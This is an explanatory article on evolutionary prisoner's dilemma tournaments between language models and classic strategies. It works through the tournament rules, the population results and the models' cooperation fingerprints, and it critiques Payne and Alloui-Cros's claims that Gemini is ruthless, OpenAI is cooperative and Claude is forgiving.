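# Strategic styles of Gemini, OpenAI and Claude models in evolutionary prisoner's dilemma tournaments

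## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and its classic strategies

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) reported that language models from three companies play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game of cooperation and betrayal, in different styles. They described Google's Gemini models as ruthless, OpenAI's models as cooperative even when this ruined them, and Anthropic's Claude as the most forgiving.

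The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players. Each chooses, without knowing what the other will do, either to cooperate or to defect, and the pair of choices fixes how many points each receives. The usual payoffs, which Payne and Alloui-Cros also used, are these, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

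When two players meet only once, defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 point instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Defection scores higher in either case, so game theorists say that it dominates. The same reasoning holds for the other player, so two players who follow it get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing course alone.

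Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose a player repeatedly meets an opponent who cooperates until the player first defects, then always defects. Defecting gains the player 2 points in the current round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3), so a player who expects enough later rounds does better to cooperate. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for this mechanism, direct reciprocity, in which cooperating or defecting now may lead the other player to do the same later.

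Cooperation can break down if the players know which round is the last. Both should defect in that round because there are no later rounds to influence. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters can avoid this problem by ending the match after each round with a fixed probability *p*, the stopping probability. A match then lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. The 2025 tournaments used stopping probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%, which give averages of ten, four and one and a third rounds.

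The "shadow of the future" is the weight that possible later rounds have in the present choice. A round five steps ahead will take place with probability (1 − *p*)⁵, which is 59% when the stopping probability *p* is 10% and about one in a thousand when it is 75%. Against an opponent who never cooperates again after a defection, a player who defects gains 2 points now. At 10%, the player can expect nine more rounds after the present one and so loses 18 points later. At 75%, the player can expect only a third of a round more and loses two thirds of a point. Defecting therefore lowers the player's expected score at 10% and raises it at 75%. The break-even point between them depends on the payoffs and on the opponent's strategy.

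### Strategies as cooperation probabilities

A strategy for the repeated game must specify what to do after every possible history, but many of the famous ones depend only on the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, usually written with the player's own move first: CC (both cooperated), CD (the player cooperated and the other defected), DC (the player defected and the other cooperated) and DD (both defected). One player's CD is therefore the other's DC.

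After the first round, a memory-one strategy chooses each move based only on the outcome of the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe it completely: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
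| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move, so its choice depends only on the second letter of the outcome. Suspicious tit-for-tat opens with a defection, to test whether the opponent will tolerate it, and then copies in the same way. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. Pal and colleagues, in their list of well-known strategies, express how often it does so as an unspecified small number *q*; Payne and Alloui-Cros chose the 10% in the table.

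Grim trigger, the opponent in the example above, cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. Four numbers are enough to describe this rule, although it seems to need a long memory, because once grim trigger has defected, the next outcome can only be DC or DD, and both lead to another D. CC can occur only if nobody has defected so far. This assumes that grim trigger opens with cooperation; a player with the same four numbers that opened with defection would defect forever.

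Win-stay lose-shift counts 3 or 5 points as a win and 0 or 1 as a loss. It repeats its move after a win and switches after a loss. So it cooperates after CC, switches to defection after CD, keeps defecting after DC, and cooperates again after DD. If it defects once by accident against a player who always cooperates, it keeps defecting and collects 5 points a round.

The name Forgiver is slightly misleading. If forgiveness means cooperating right after the other player has exploited you (after CD), Forgiver never forgives, while generous tit-for-tat does so 10% of the time. Forgiver retaliates once and then tries to make peace by cooperating after DD, where tit-for-tat would keep defecting. Another name for it, "Firm but Fair", is more accurate. The distinction matters for any claim that a language model is "forgiving", because a player can be generous in one of these situations and harsh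 in another. Cooperating after CD means accepting a loss without retaliating. After DC it means giving up a profitable exploitation, and after DD it means risking a payoff of zero to end mutual defection.

The 2025 tournaments included seven of the strategies in the table, all but Forgiver, always cooperate and always defect. Payne and Alloui-Cros added three players that need to look back more than one round. Prober opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate. If the opponent does not retaliate against the defection, Prober continues as tit-for-tat. If the opponent does, Prober defects for the rest of the match. (Payne and Alloui-Cros mention "tit for two tats" as another name for Prober, but Pal and colleagues use that name for a different rule, which defects only after two defections in a row.) Gradual answers a defection with as many defections as the opponent has made so far in the match,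 then cooperates for two rounds as a peace offer.

The third, the Bayesian player, is the most elaborate. It assumes the opponent is one of four types, which are tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect, and assigns each a probability. After every move it updates these probabilities using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and then makes the best reply to the most likely type. If the opponent opens with a defection, only always defect fits, and the best reply is to defect as well. Suspicious tit-for-tat also opens with a defection but is not on the list, so the player will at first mistake it for always defect. As long as both sides cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate look alike, and the player can only tell them apart by defecting, after which grim trigger will never cooperate again.

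### One stray defection

The differences between these rules appear mainly after a player defects. In the table below, two copies of the same strategy, A and B, play five rounds, and A defects by accident in the second. A's move comes first in each pair.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (A slips) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, D | D, D |
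| 4 | D, C | D, D | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | D, D | C, C |
| Points for A and B | 13 and 13 | 10 and 10 | 15 and 10 |

With two tit-for-tat players, in round 3 B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles every round after that, and each averages 2.5 points a round, down from 3. Two grim trigger players do worse. B defects from round 3 and A from round 4, after which both earn 1 point a round until the match ends. A still cooperates in round 3 because the rule, as Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it, responds only to the opponent's defections. The four-number version also responds to A's own slip, so both players would defect from round 3. Two win-stay lose-shift players return to full cooperation by round 4, after one round of mutual defection, although B never recovers the points it lost.

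Generous tit-for-tat can end the tit-for-tat feud, but slowly. In every round of the feud, one player has just suffered a defection and has a 10% chance of cooperating anyway, so the feud would take ten rounds to end on average. With a 10% chance that the match stops after each round, the chance that one of them forgives in time is about 47%. Two Forgivers do no better here than two plain tit-for-tat players, because they differ from tit-for-tat only after mutual defection, which never occurs in this feud.

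Suspicious tit-for-tat, Prober, Alternator and Random all defect without provocation, so a field that contains them produces such episodes all the time, even without accidents. When suspicious tit-for-tat meets ordinary tit-for-tat, the alternating feud begins in the first round and lasts the whole match.

### From Axelrod's tournaments to evolutionary ones

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to find out which strategy does best in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first, in which decision rules submitted mainly by experts in game theory played against one another. Tit-for-tat won against far more elaborate entries. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that it won again in the second tournament, even though the 62 entrants knew the results of the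 first and could design their rules accordingly. Tit-for-tat can at best tie with its opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It won on total points by settling into long runs of mutual cooperation with rules that also cooperated, while more aggressive rules beat their opponents but gained few points by doing so.

A tournament of this kind happens once, with a fixed list of players, whereas an evolutionary tournament has several phases and changes the population between them. In each phase, every player plays every other. The organisers then compare the strategies' average scores, adding copies of those that scored well and removing copies of those that scored badly, which may disappear. The 2025 tournaments ran for five phases. The language models did not learn anything from one phase to the next, and only the number of copies of each player changed.

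How well a strategy does therefore depends on the other players. Consider a group of four in which everyone plays a ten-round match against everyone else. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each from their match, and two players who always defect earn 10 each. When tit-for-tat meets a defector, the defector takes 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while tit-for-tat gets 9. A single tit-for-tat player among three defectors therefore earns 27 points over its three matches and each defector earns 34, so tit-for-tat begins to die out. Replacing one defector with a second tit-for-tat player reverses the result, with the tit-for-tat players earning 48 points each and the defectors 38.

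## Which players survived the 2025 tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven evolutionary tournaments. Six had the same twelve kinds of player: the ten classic strategies, one Google model and one OpenAI model. The seventh added Anthropic's Claude and kept only two of the classic strategies. According to 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*, the paper had not yet been peer reviewed when it appeared.

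Payne and Alloui-Cros's claim to have run the "first ever" series of evolutionary prisoner's dilemma tournaments between classic strategies and models from the leading AI companies is true only in a narrow sense. In January 2025, Willis, Du and colleagues had already published *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, an evolutionary study of the game that also entered models' strategies in a tournament against eleven human-written ones. Those models wrote a whole strategy beforehand, and a program then played it. Payne and Alloui-Cros had the models choose each move during the match and compete with the classic strategies for places in one changing population.

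### Models, matches and prompt

Payne and Alloui-Cros tested two pairs of models, which they call basic and advanced. The basic pair, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, played one tournament at a stopping probability of 10% and one at 25%. The advanced pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, played one each at 10%, 25% and 75%, plus a second at 10% with "mutation", in which the researchers put a Random player back into the population in every phase. Claude 3 Haiku joined the advanced pair for the seventh tournament, the all-model contest, which was also played at 10%, so everything the paper reports about Claude comes from one small model in one tournament.

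Even the advanced models were modest for their time. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, called the whole set "quite basic models" in *Import AI 420*. In The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, the writer doubts whether much stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4, would play the same way. All three companies have since released successors. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini, among others, in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*.

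Each of the six two-company tournaments started with two copies of every kind of player, for a total of 24. Every player played every other, which made 276 matches per phase. Each match had a set chance of ending after every round and stopped at 30 rounds if it lasted that long. When the chance was 10%, about one match in twenty reached this cap, which lowered the average length from 10 rounds to about 9.6. At 25% and 75%, matches almost never reached it.

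Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the stopping probability, up to 20 moves of the match's history and the goal of maximising its total score. It had to write down its reasoning and then a single letter, C or D. Every model got the same wording, and nothing carried over from one match to the next. The researchers' description of the prompt doesn't mention phases, copies or selection. So the models were trying to score many points, although the tournaments rewarded outscoring the rest of the field.

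Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. Payne and Alloui-Cros set it to 0.7 for GPT-4o-mini and Claude but left Gemini at Google's default, which could explain some of the difference in play.

### How scores became copies

After each phase a program worked out every strategy's fitness, which is its average score per move over all its copies. It then took the mean fitness of the strategies present, counting each strategy once however many copies it had. The number of copies for the next phase came from this formula:

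new copies = old copies × (fitness ÷ mean fitness)²

Squaring exaggerates differences, so a strategy that scores 10% above the mean earns 21% more copies. But the program rounded the result to a whole number. Suppose the mean fitness is 2.6 points a move. A strategy with two copies that averages 2.90 gets 2 × (2.90 ÷ 2.6)² = 2.49, which rounds back to 2. At 2.91 it gets 2.51, which rounds up to 3. The strategy keeps both copies until its average falls to about 2.25.

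In general, a strategy with two copies must score about 12% above the mean to gain one and about 13% below it to lose one. The margins shrink as a strategy spreads:

| Copies now | Score needed to gain a copy | Score at which it loses a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% above the mean | 29% below |
| 2 | 12% above | 13% below |
| 5 | 5% above | 5% below |
| 16 | 1.6% above | 1.6% below |

The rounded numbers might not add up to the original 24, so the program corrected the total. If there were too many players, it removed copies of the lowest-scoring strategy, then of the next lowest if none were left. If there were too few, it added copies of the highest-scoring strategy. A strategy could therefore gain several copies by coming first, or lose several by coming last, even if the margin was narrow.

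Five phases leave room for only four of these updates, because no sixth phase follows the fifth.

### One run of each tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and a single run cannot show how much of the result is due to chance. Chance affects the length of every match, the models' replies, and the moves of Random and generous tit-for-tat.

Other researchers have repeated their own experiments. Willis and colleagues ran their tournament against human-written strategies 200 times. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), each pair of players met 20 times with different random seeds. Zúñiga Bolívar simulated the evolution of each starting population 500 times. In one condition, which used strategies written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, cooperative strategies took over the population in 49% of the runs, neutral ones in another 49% and aggressive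 ones in 2%, so a single run could easily have been misleading. Zúñiga Bolívar's simulation picks the players to copy and replace partly at random, though. Payne and Alloui-Cros's update rule has no such randomness, so their results should vary less.

Tournaments between language models are also more expensive to repeat. A program can play an already written strategy thousands of times for almost nothing, but each of the 31,949 moves in the 2025 tournaments needed a new reply from a company's model.

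### Survivors in the ten-round matches

These are the populations that entered the fifth phase of the two-company tournaments:

| Player | Basic, 10% | Basic, 25% | Advanced, 10% | Advanced, 25% | Advanced, 75% | Advanced, 10% with mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
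| Generous tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradual | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Prober | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternator | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

At 10%, both language models and six of the classic strategies survived every time. The only players to die out were Alternator, Prober, suspicious tit-for-tat and Random, all of which defect without provocation. A model only had to do better than the worst of these to survive.

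Scores per move give a finer comparison. The ranks below are out of twelve.

| Tournament | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% | 2.543 (8th) | 2.669 (7th) |
| Basic, 25% | 2.560 (9th) | 2.565 (7th) |
| Advanced, 10% | 2.793 (7th) | 2.803 (6th) |
| Advanced, 25% | 2.718 (4th) | 2.657 (8th) |
| Advanced, 75% | 2.207 (4th) | 2.171 (7th) |
| Advanced, 10% with mutation | 2.825 (7th) | 2.745 (8th) |

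Neither model ever ranked above fourth, and they mostly came sixth to eighth, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the models as "highly competitive". The newer models scored more than the older ones at both 10% and 25%. Part of that gain may have come from their opponents, since each new model also played against the other.

The leading strategies differed between the basic tournament and the one with the advanced models. In the basic tournament at 10%, win-stay lose-shift finished with six copies and grim trigger with five. In the tournament with the advanced models, each finished with two, and the Bayesian player led with seven. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the change partly to Gemini, whose older version cooperated less. But at most two of any player's 23 opponents were Gemini copies, so they had limited influence on another strategy's average.

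As evidence, Payne and Alloui-Cros compare Gemini's average score per match against win-stay lose-shift, which rose from 29.3 points with the basic model to 37.7 with the advanced one. But these averages depend on match length as well as quality of play. No player can average much more than 3 points a round against win-stay lose-shift over a match (constant defection, for instance, alternately scores 5 and 1), so even perfect play would score only about 31 points in matches of the expected 9.6 rounds. The advanced model's 20 matches must therefore have run longer than expected, by chance.

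The Bayesian player's lead is better supported, because the player also did well with mutation and in the all-model contest, but the update rule probably enlarged that lead. The Bayesian player went from two copies to four after the first phase, when Alternator and suspicious tit-for-tat lost one each. If it was the top scorer in that phase, the correction to the total alone could have given it both extra copies.

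The comparison between Gemini and OpenAI at 10% is much weaker. OpenAI finished the ordinary advanced tournament with three copies to Gemini's two, and Gemini finished ahead in the one with mutation. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this reversal as evidence that Gemini is the more flexible player. They write that Gemini finished the mutation tournament with four copies, twice as many as OpenAI, but it has three in their table. Going by the table, each model's lead was one copy.

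In the ordinary tournament, OpenAI's and Gemini's scores differed by only 0.01 points per move. OpenAI gained its third copy after the second phase, either because it scored at least 12% above the mean in that phase or because it came first and received a spare copy. That one phase put it ahead of Gemini for the rest of the tournament, although it ranked only sixth overall.

The paper's description of how the classic strategies fared in the mutation tournament also differs from the table. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that "the more deterministic reciprocators are eliminated". Suspicious tit-for-tat died out, but tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which are just as deterministic, both kept their two copies.

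### The population that never changed

At 25% the populations barely changed. With the basic models, Prober lost one copy and tit-for-tat gained one. With the advanced models, all twelve players had two copies throughout. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that the basic OpenAI model declined at 25% because it was too cooperative, but here too their table differs from the text, listing two copies of the model in every phase.

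They call 25% an "Equilibrium Sweet Spot", where matches are short enough for naive strategies to do badly and long enough for cooperation to last. Much of the stability comes from rounding. The population does not change when every strategy scores between 87% and 112% of the mean, so one player could outscore another by more than a quarter in every phase without increasing its share of the population.

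Rounding also stops small leads from building up. In the advanced tournament, Gemini averaged 2.3% more points per move than OpenAI. If the program had kept fractions of copies, that lead would have given Gemini about 20% more copies than OpenAI after four updates. Instead, every update rounded both back to two copies. Even Random kept both its copies in both tournaments at 25%.

The same rounding rule produced plenty of change at 10%, so rounding alone cannot explain the lack of change at 25%. The scores must also have been closer together, probably because shorter matches gave feuds and grim trigger's permanent punishment fewer rounds to drive them apart. Close scores do not establish an equilibrium, in which a player that happened to gain a copy would tend to lose it again. The tournament could not test for one because no player ever gained a copy.

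Payne and Alloui-Cros also conclude that stability is "U-shaped", meaning populations change least at intermediate stopping probabilities. They measure change by comparing the numbers of copies from phase to phase, so their measure too misses differences that rounding removes.

### Collapse at 75%

At 75% ten of the twelve players died out within three updates.

| Phase | Gemini | Suspicious tit-for-tat | OpenAI | All others |
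|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Three quarters of these matches lasted a single round. At least eight of the twelve kinds of player, including OpenAI's model, always opened with cooperation, so defecting against them in the first round earned 5 points instead of the 3 for cooperating. Gemini, which defected almost every time, doubled its copies after the first phase. Doubling normally requires a score about a third above the mean, so Gemini's advantage was large and not a product of rounding.

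Payne and Alloui-Cros credit Gemini with recognising that the game had become close to a single round. Suspicious tit-for-tat ignores the stopping probability, yet it kept pace with Gemini for two updates because it always opens with a defection. Survival alone therefore doesn't show whether a player worked out the best move or followed a fixed rule that happened to suit the conditions.

OpenAI's model had been eliminated by the third phase, even though its average score, 2.171 points a move, was close to Gemini's 2.207. Payne and Alloui-Cros explain that Gemini only had to beat the population average in each phase, which it did and OpenAI's model did not. The two averages also cover different phases. OpenAI's comes from the first two, when there were still many cooperators to earn points with, while Gemini's includes the last two, when it met only suspicious tit-for-tat and copies of itself,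 and nearly every round was mutual defection at 1 point each. If the average gives each phase equal weight, Gemini must have earned about 3 points a move in the first three phases.

Gemini ranked only fourth by score in a tournament where it ended up with two thirds of the population, probably because players that died out early missed the last phases, when scores were lowest. By then the survivors were scoring about a third of what they could have scored by cooperating with each other.

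Luck played a large part in the order in which the others died out. After the first phase, Gradual lost both its copies and tit-for-tat kept both. Yet the two strategies play identically for the first two rounds, as Payne and Alloui-Cros describe them, and only one match in sixteen reaches a third. Under the formula alone, Gradual would have lost both copies only if it had scored less than half the mean, which is hard to believe when tit-for-tat lost none. The correction to the total is the more likely cause. Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat had gained four copies between them, so the program had to remove four from the strategies that came last, Gradual and Prober.

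### The all-model contest

The seventh tournament had 20 players, with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and Random, which made 190 matches per phase. Because language models were most of the population, they made 12,355 moves, compared with 1,572 in the tournament at 75%.

| Phase | Gemini | Bayesian | Claude | OpenAI | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
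| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

404 Media reported that Gemini "came out on top", which is true among the language models, though the Bayesian player tied with it. Payne and Alloui-Cros emphasise that Claude, the most forgiving of the three, finished ahead of OpenAI. The update after the third phase alone produced the final order. Before it, OpenAI had as many copies as Gemini and one more than Claude.

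Payne and Alloui-Cros do not report scores per move for this contest, so the size of OpenAI's shortfall is unknown, but it could have been small. The scores in the next table are invented, but applying the update rule to them and the real phase 3 population gives exactly the real phase 4 population.

| Player | Copies in phase 3 | Invented score per move | Result of the formula | Rounded | After correcting the total |
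|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5 | 2.90 | 5.79 | 6 | 6 |
| Bayesian | 5 | 2.90 | 5.79 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude | 4 | 2.87 | 4.54 | 5 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 2.80 | 5.40 | 5 | 3 |
| Random | 1 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |

Random's low score pulls the mean down to 2.69, so the other four all score above it and the rounded copy counts add up to 23. The program must remove three players, starting with Random's last copy and then two from OpenAI, the next lowest. OpenAI scores only 2.4% less than Claude, yet it drops from five copies to three while Claude rises from four to five. The real gap may have been wider, but the final populations are not evidence of that.

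The field was also unusually cooperative. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves, and Gemini's rate was its highest in any tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that Gemini cooperated more because it realised that its opponents were not simple automatons. A simpler possibility is that Gemini had far fewer unprovoked defections to answer, since Alternator, Prober and suspicious tit-for-tat were absent and Random was down to one copy after the first phase. Any player that returns cooperation for cooperation will cooperate more often against such opponents, even if its strategy stays the same.

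## How match histories were turned into styles

A player's overall cooperation rate depends so much on its opponents that it is a poor guide to the player's strategy. To describe a style, one needs to know how the player responds to particular situations, so Payne and Alloui-Cros used the move records of each tournament to calculate how often each model cooperated after each of CC, CD, DC and DD. They call these four probabilities the model's "strategic fingerprint".

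The calculation consists of sorting and dividing. Take every decision a model made from the second round of a match onward and sort it by the outcome of the round before. Then, for each of the four outcomes, divide the number of times the model cooperated by the number of decisions. Suppose one match went like this:

| Round | Player | Opponent | Outcome of the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | none |
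| 2 | C | D | CC |
| 3 | D | C | CD |
| 4 | C | C | DC |
| 5 | C | D | CC |
| 6 | C | C | CD |

The player made two decisions after CC and cooperated both times, so its probability of cooperating after CC is 1. It made two after CD and cooperated once, which gives 0.5. It made one after DC and cooperated, which gives 1. DD never occurred, so the probability after DD is undefined. The opening move is not counted because no round came before it. Payne and Alloui-Cros pooled each model's decisions from all its matches in a tournament, regardless of opponent.

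### The numbers behind the labels

These are the fingerprints from the all-model contest, the only tournament that included Claude:

| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Claude (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |
| Gemini (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |

After mutual cooperation, all three models almost always cooperated again. They differed in what they did after either player defected, which was uncommon in this contest.

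"Forgiving", the label for Claude, has the clearest support. Claude cooperated 63% of the time immediately after an opponent had exploited it, more than either rival, and it was also the most likely to cooperate after exploiting an opponent (DC) and after mutual defection (DD). But it broke off mutual cooperation more often than the others, in 1.3% of cases against 0.8% for Gemini and 0.4% for OpenAI, though all three rates are tiny. Claude stood out for returning to cooperation quickly after a conflict, although it was no better than the others at avoiding one.

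Gemini earns the label "ruthless" in the other three columns. It retaliated 91% of the time after an opponent exploited it, and it defected again 84% of the time after exploiting an opponent itself. Among the classic strategies, its fingerprint is closest to grim trigger's (1, 0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat always returns to cooperation after DC, which Gemini rarely did. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as exploiting cooperative opponents. It did keep exploiting them once it had started, but it cooperated 99.2% of the time after CC, so there is no sign that it started often. 404 Media repeated another of their remarks, "If you defect against Gemini, it will remember and punish you". The fingerprint shows the punishment but can't show whether Gemini remembers, because each number covers only the very next move.

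The evidence for calling OpenAI's model "cooperative" is weaker here. It had the highest probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation (CC), but its overall cooperation rate was 95.7%, almost the same as Claude's 95.8%, and Gemini's was 92.5%. Payne and Alloui-Cros call it "very forgiving" after a successful defection, which is an odd description because it defected again about two times in three. The evidence is much stronger in the tournament with a 75% chance of stopping, where OpenAI's model kept cooperating and Gemini did not.

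### How long a quarrel would last

These differences are easier to interpret if we calculate how quickly each model would return to mutual cooperation with a copy of itself after one copy defects by accident. If both copies follow the model's fingerprint as a memory-one strategy, their play forms a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next round depend only on the current one.

Take Claude. After the accident, one copy has just experienced DC and cooperates next with probability 0.647. The other has experienced CD and cooperates with probability 0.626. So:

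- both cooperate with probability 0.647 × 0.626 = 0.405, and the quarrel is over;
- both defect with probability 0.353 × 0.374 = 0.132;
- one cooperates and the other defects with the remaining probability, 0.463.

If both have defected, each cooperates next with probability 0.397. The chance that both cooperate is 0.158, that neither does is 0.364, and that only one does is 0.479.

Let *M* be the expected number of rounds until both cooperate, starting from a round in which only one of them defected, and *D* the same number starting from a round in which both did. Then:

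*M* = 1 + 0.463*M* + 0.132*D*

*D* = 1 + 0.479*M* + 0.364*D*

The 1 counts the next round, and the other terms add the further wait if that round doesn't end the quarrel. The second equation gives *D* = 1.57 + 0.75*M*. Putting this into the first gives *M* = 2.8, so two Claudes would need about three rounds. The same calculation for the other models gives very different results:

| Model | Both cooperate in the next round | Both defect in the next round | Expected rounds to restore cooperation | Chance of restoring it before the match ends |
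|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 40.5% | 13.2% | 2.8 | 77% |
| OpenAI | 15.3% | 35.7% | 11.9 | 46% |
| Gemini | 1.4% | 76.4% | 48.6 | 15% |

A match at a 10% stopping probability lasts about ten rounds on average, so two Geminis would usually not have returned to mutual cooperation by the time it ended. (The last column allows for the random ending but not for the 30-round cap, which would lower the figures slightly.) Gemini is so slow because the pair usually falls straight into mutual defection, and both copies then have to cooperate in the same round to get out. The chance of that is only 0.151², or 2.3%.

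Two generous tit-for-tat players take ten rounds on average to recover, so OpenAI's model recovers about as quickly as they do, and Claude much more quickly.

The example assumes that the models react only to the last round, but in the tournament they saw up to 20 past moves. Gemini might well be more lenient towards a single defection after nine rounds of cooperation than its fingerprint suggests.

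### The same models among classic strategies

The advanced Gemini and OpenAI models also played two tournaments at 10% against the ten classic strategies, one ordinary and one with mutation. Their fingerprints were harsher in these two tournaments. The last column is calculated as above.

| Model and tournament | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Expected rounds to restore cooperation |
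|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 | 55 |
| OpenAI, mutation | 0.993 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.116 | 22 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 | 145 |
| Gemini, mutation | 0.991 | 0.110 | 0.188 | 0.065 | 150 |

OpenAI's model forgave an exploitation 15.5% of the time in the ordinary tournament and 47.3% of the time in the all-model contest, a range The Decoder also noted. The model, stopping probability and instructions were the same in both, and only the opponents differed. The supposedly forgiving OpenAI model also took longer to restore cooperation in the ordinary tournament (55 rounds) than the supposedly ruthless Gemini did in the all-model contest (49 rounds). A statement such as "OpenAI's model forgives half the time" is therefore meaningful only with a list of opponents.

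The order of the two models is much more stable. In all three tournaments at 10%, OpenAI's model was more likely than Gemini to cooperate after CD, DC and DD, although two of the gaps after DD are around one percentage point. If "ruthless" means only that Gemini was harsher than OpenAI's model in the same tournaments, the evidence for it is fairly good.

In the mutation tournament, where the Random strategy returned in every phase, forgiveness rose from 0.155 to 0.234 for OpenAI and from 0.034 to 0.110 for Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapted to a noisier environment and learned to forgive Random's defections.

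The paper's population tables make this explanation doubtful, because the models faced about as much noise in the ordinary tournament as in the one with mutation. Random survived until the fourth phase of the ordinary tournament without any help. It had 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 copies in the five phases of that tournament, and 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the mutation tournament, for a total of six in each. Alternator, Prober and suspicious tit-for-tat, which also defect unprovoked, had 17 copies over the five phases of the ordinary tournament and 15 with mutation.

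If the two environments were so similar, the tournaments were nearly repeats of each other, and part of the change in the fingerprints is probably due to chance. But the mix of players diverged in other ways, with the Bayesian player spreading further in the ordinary tournament and generous tit-for-tat spreading further in the one with mutation, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of chance.

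Gemini's probability of cooperating after CD tripled, but this would not have shortened quarrels between two Geminis. They spend most of a quarrel in mutual defection, and Gemini's probability of cooperating after DD fell from 0.083 to 0.065, so the expected recovery time stayed at around 150 rounds. The probability after CD is therefore misleading on its own as a measure of how conciliatory Gemini had become.

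### When persistent defection pays

Whether harshness is a good strategy depends on the opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros report how both versions of Gemini did at 10% against two classic strategies that never defect first:

| Opponent | Gemini version | Matches | Gemini's average score per match | Gemini's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | Advanced | 20 | 37.65 | 79.4% |
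| Win-stay lose-shift | Basic | 38 | 29.34 | 61.3% |
| Grim trigger | Advanced | 20 | 21.90 | 70.1% |
| Grim trigger | Basic | 34 | 24.55 | 67.8% |

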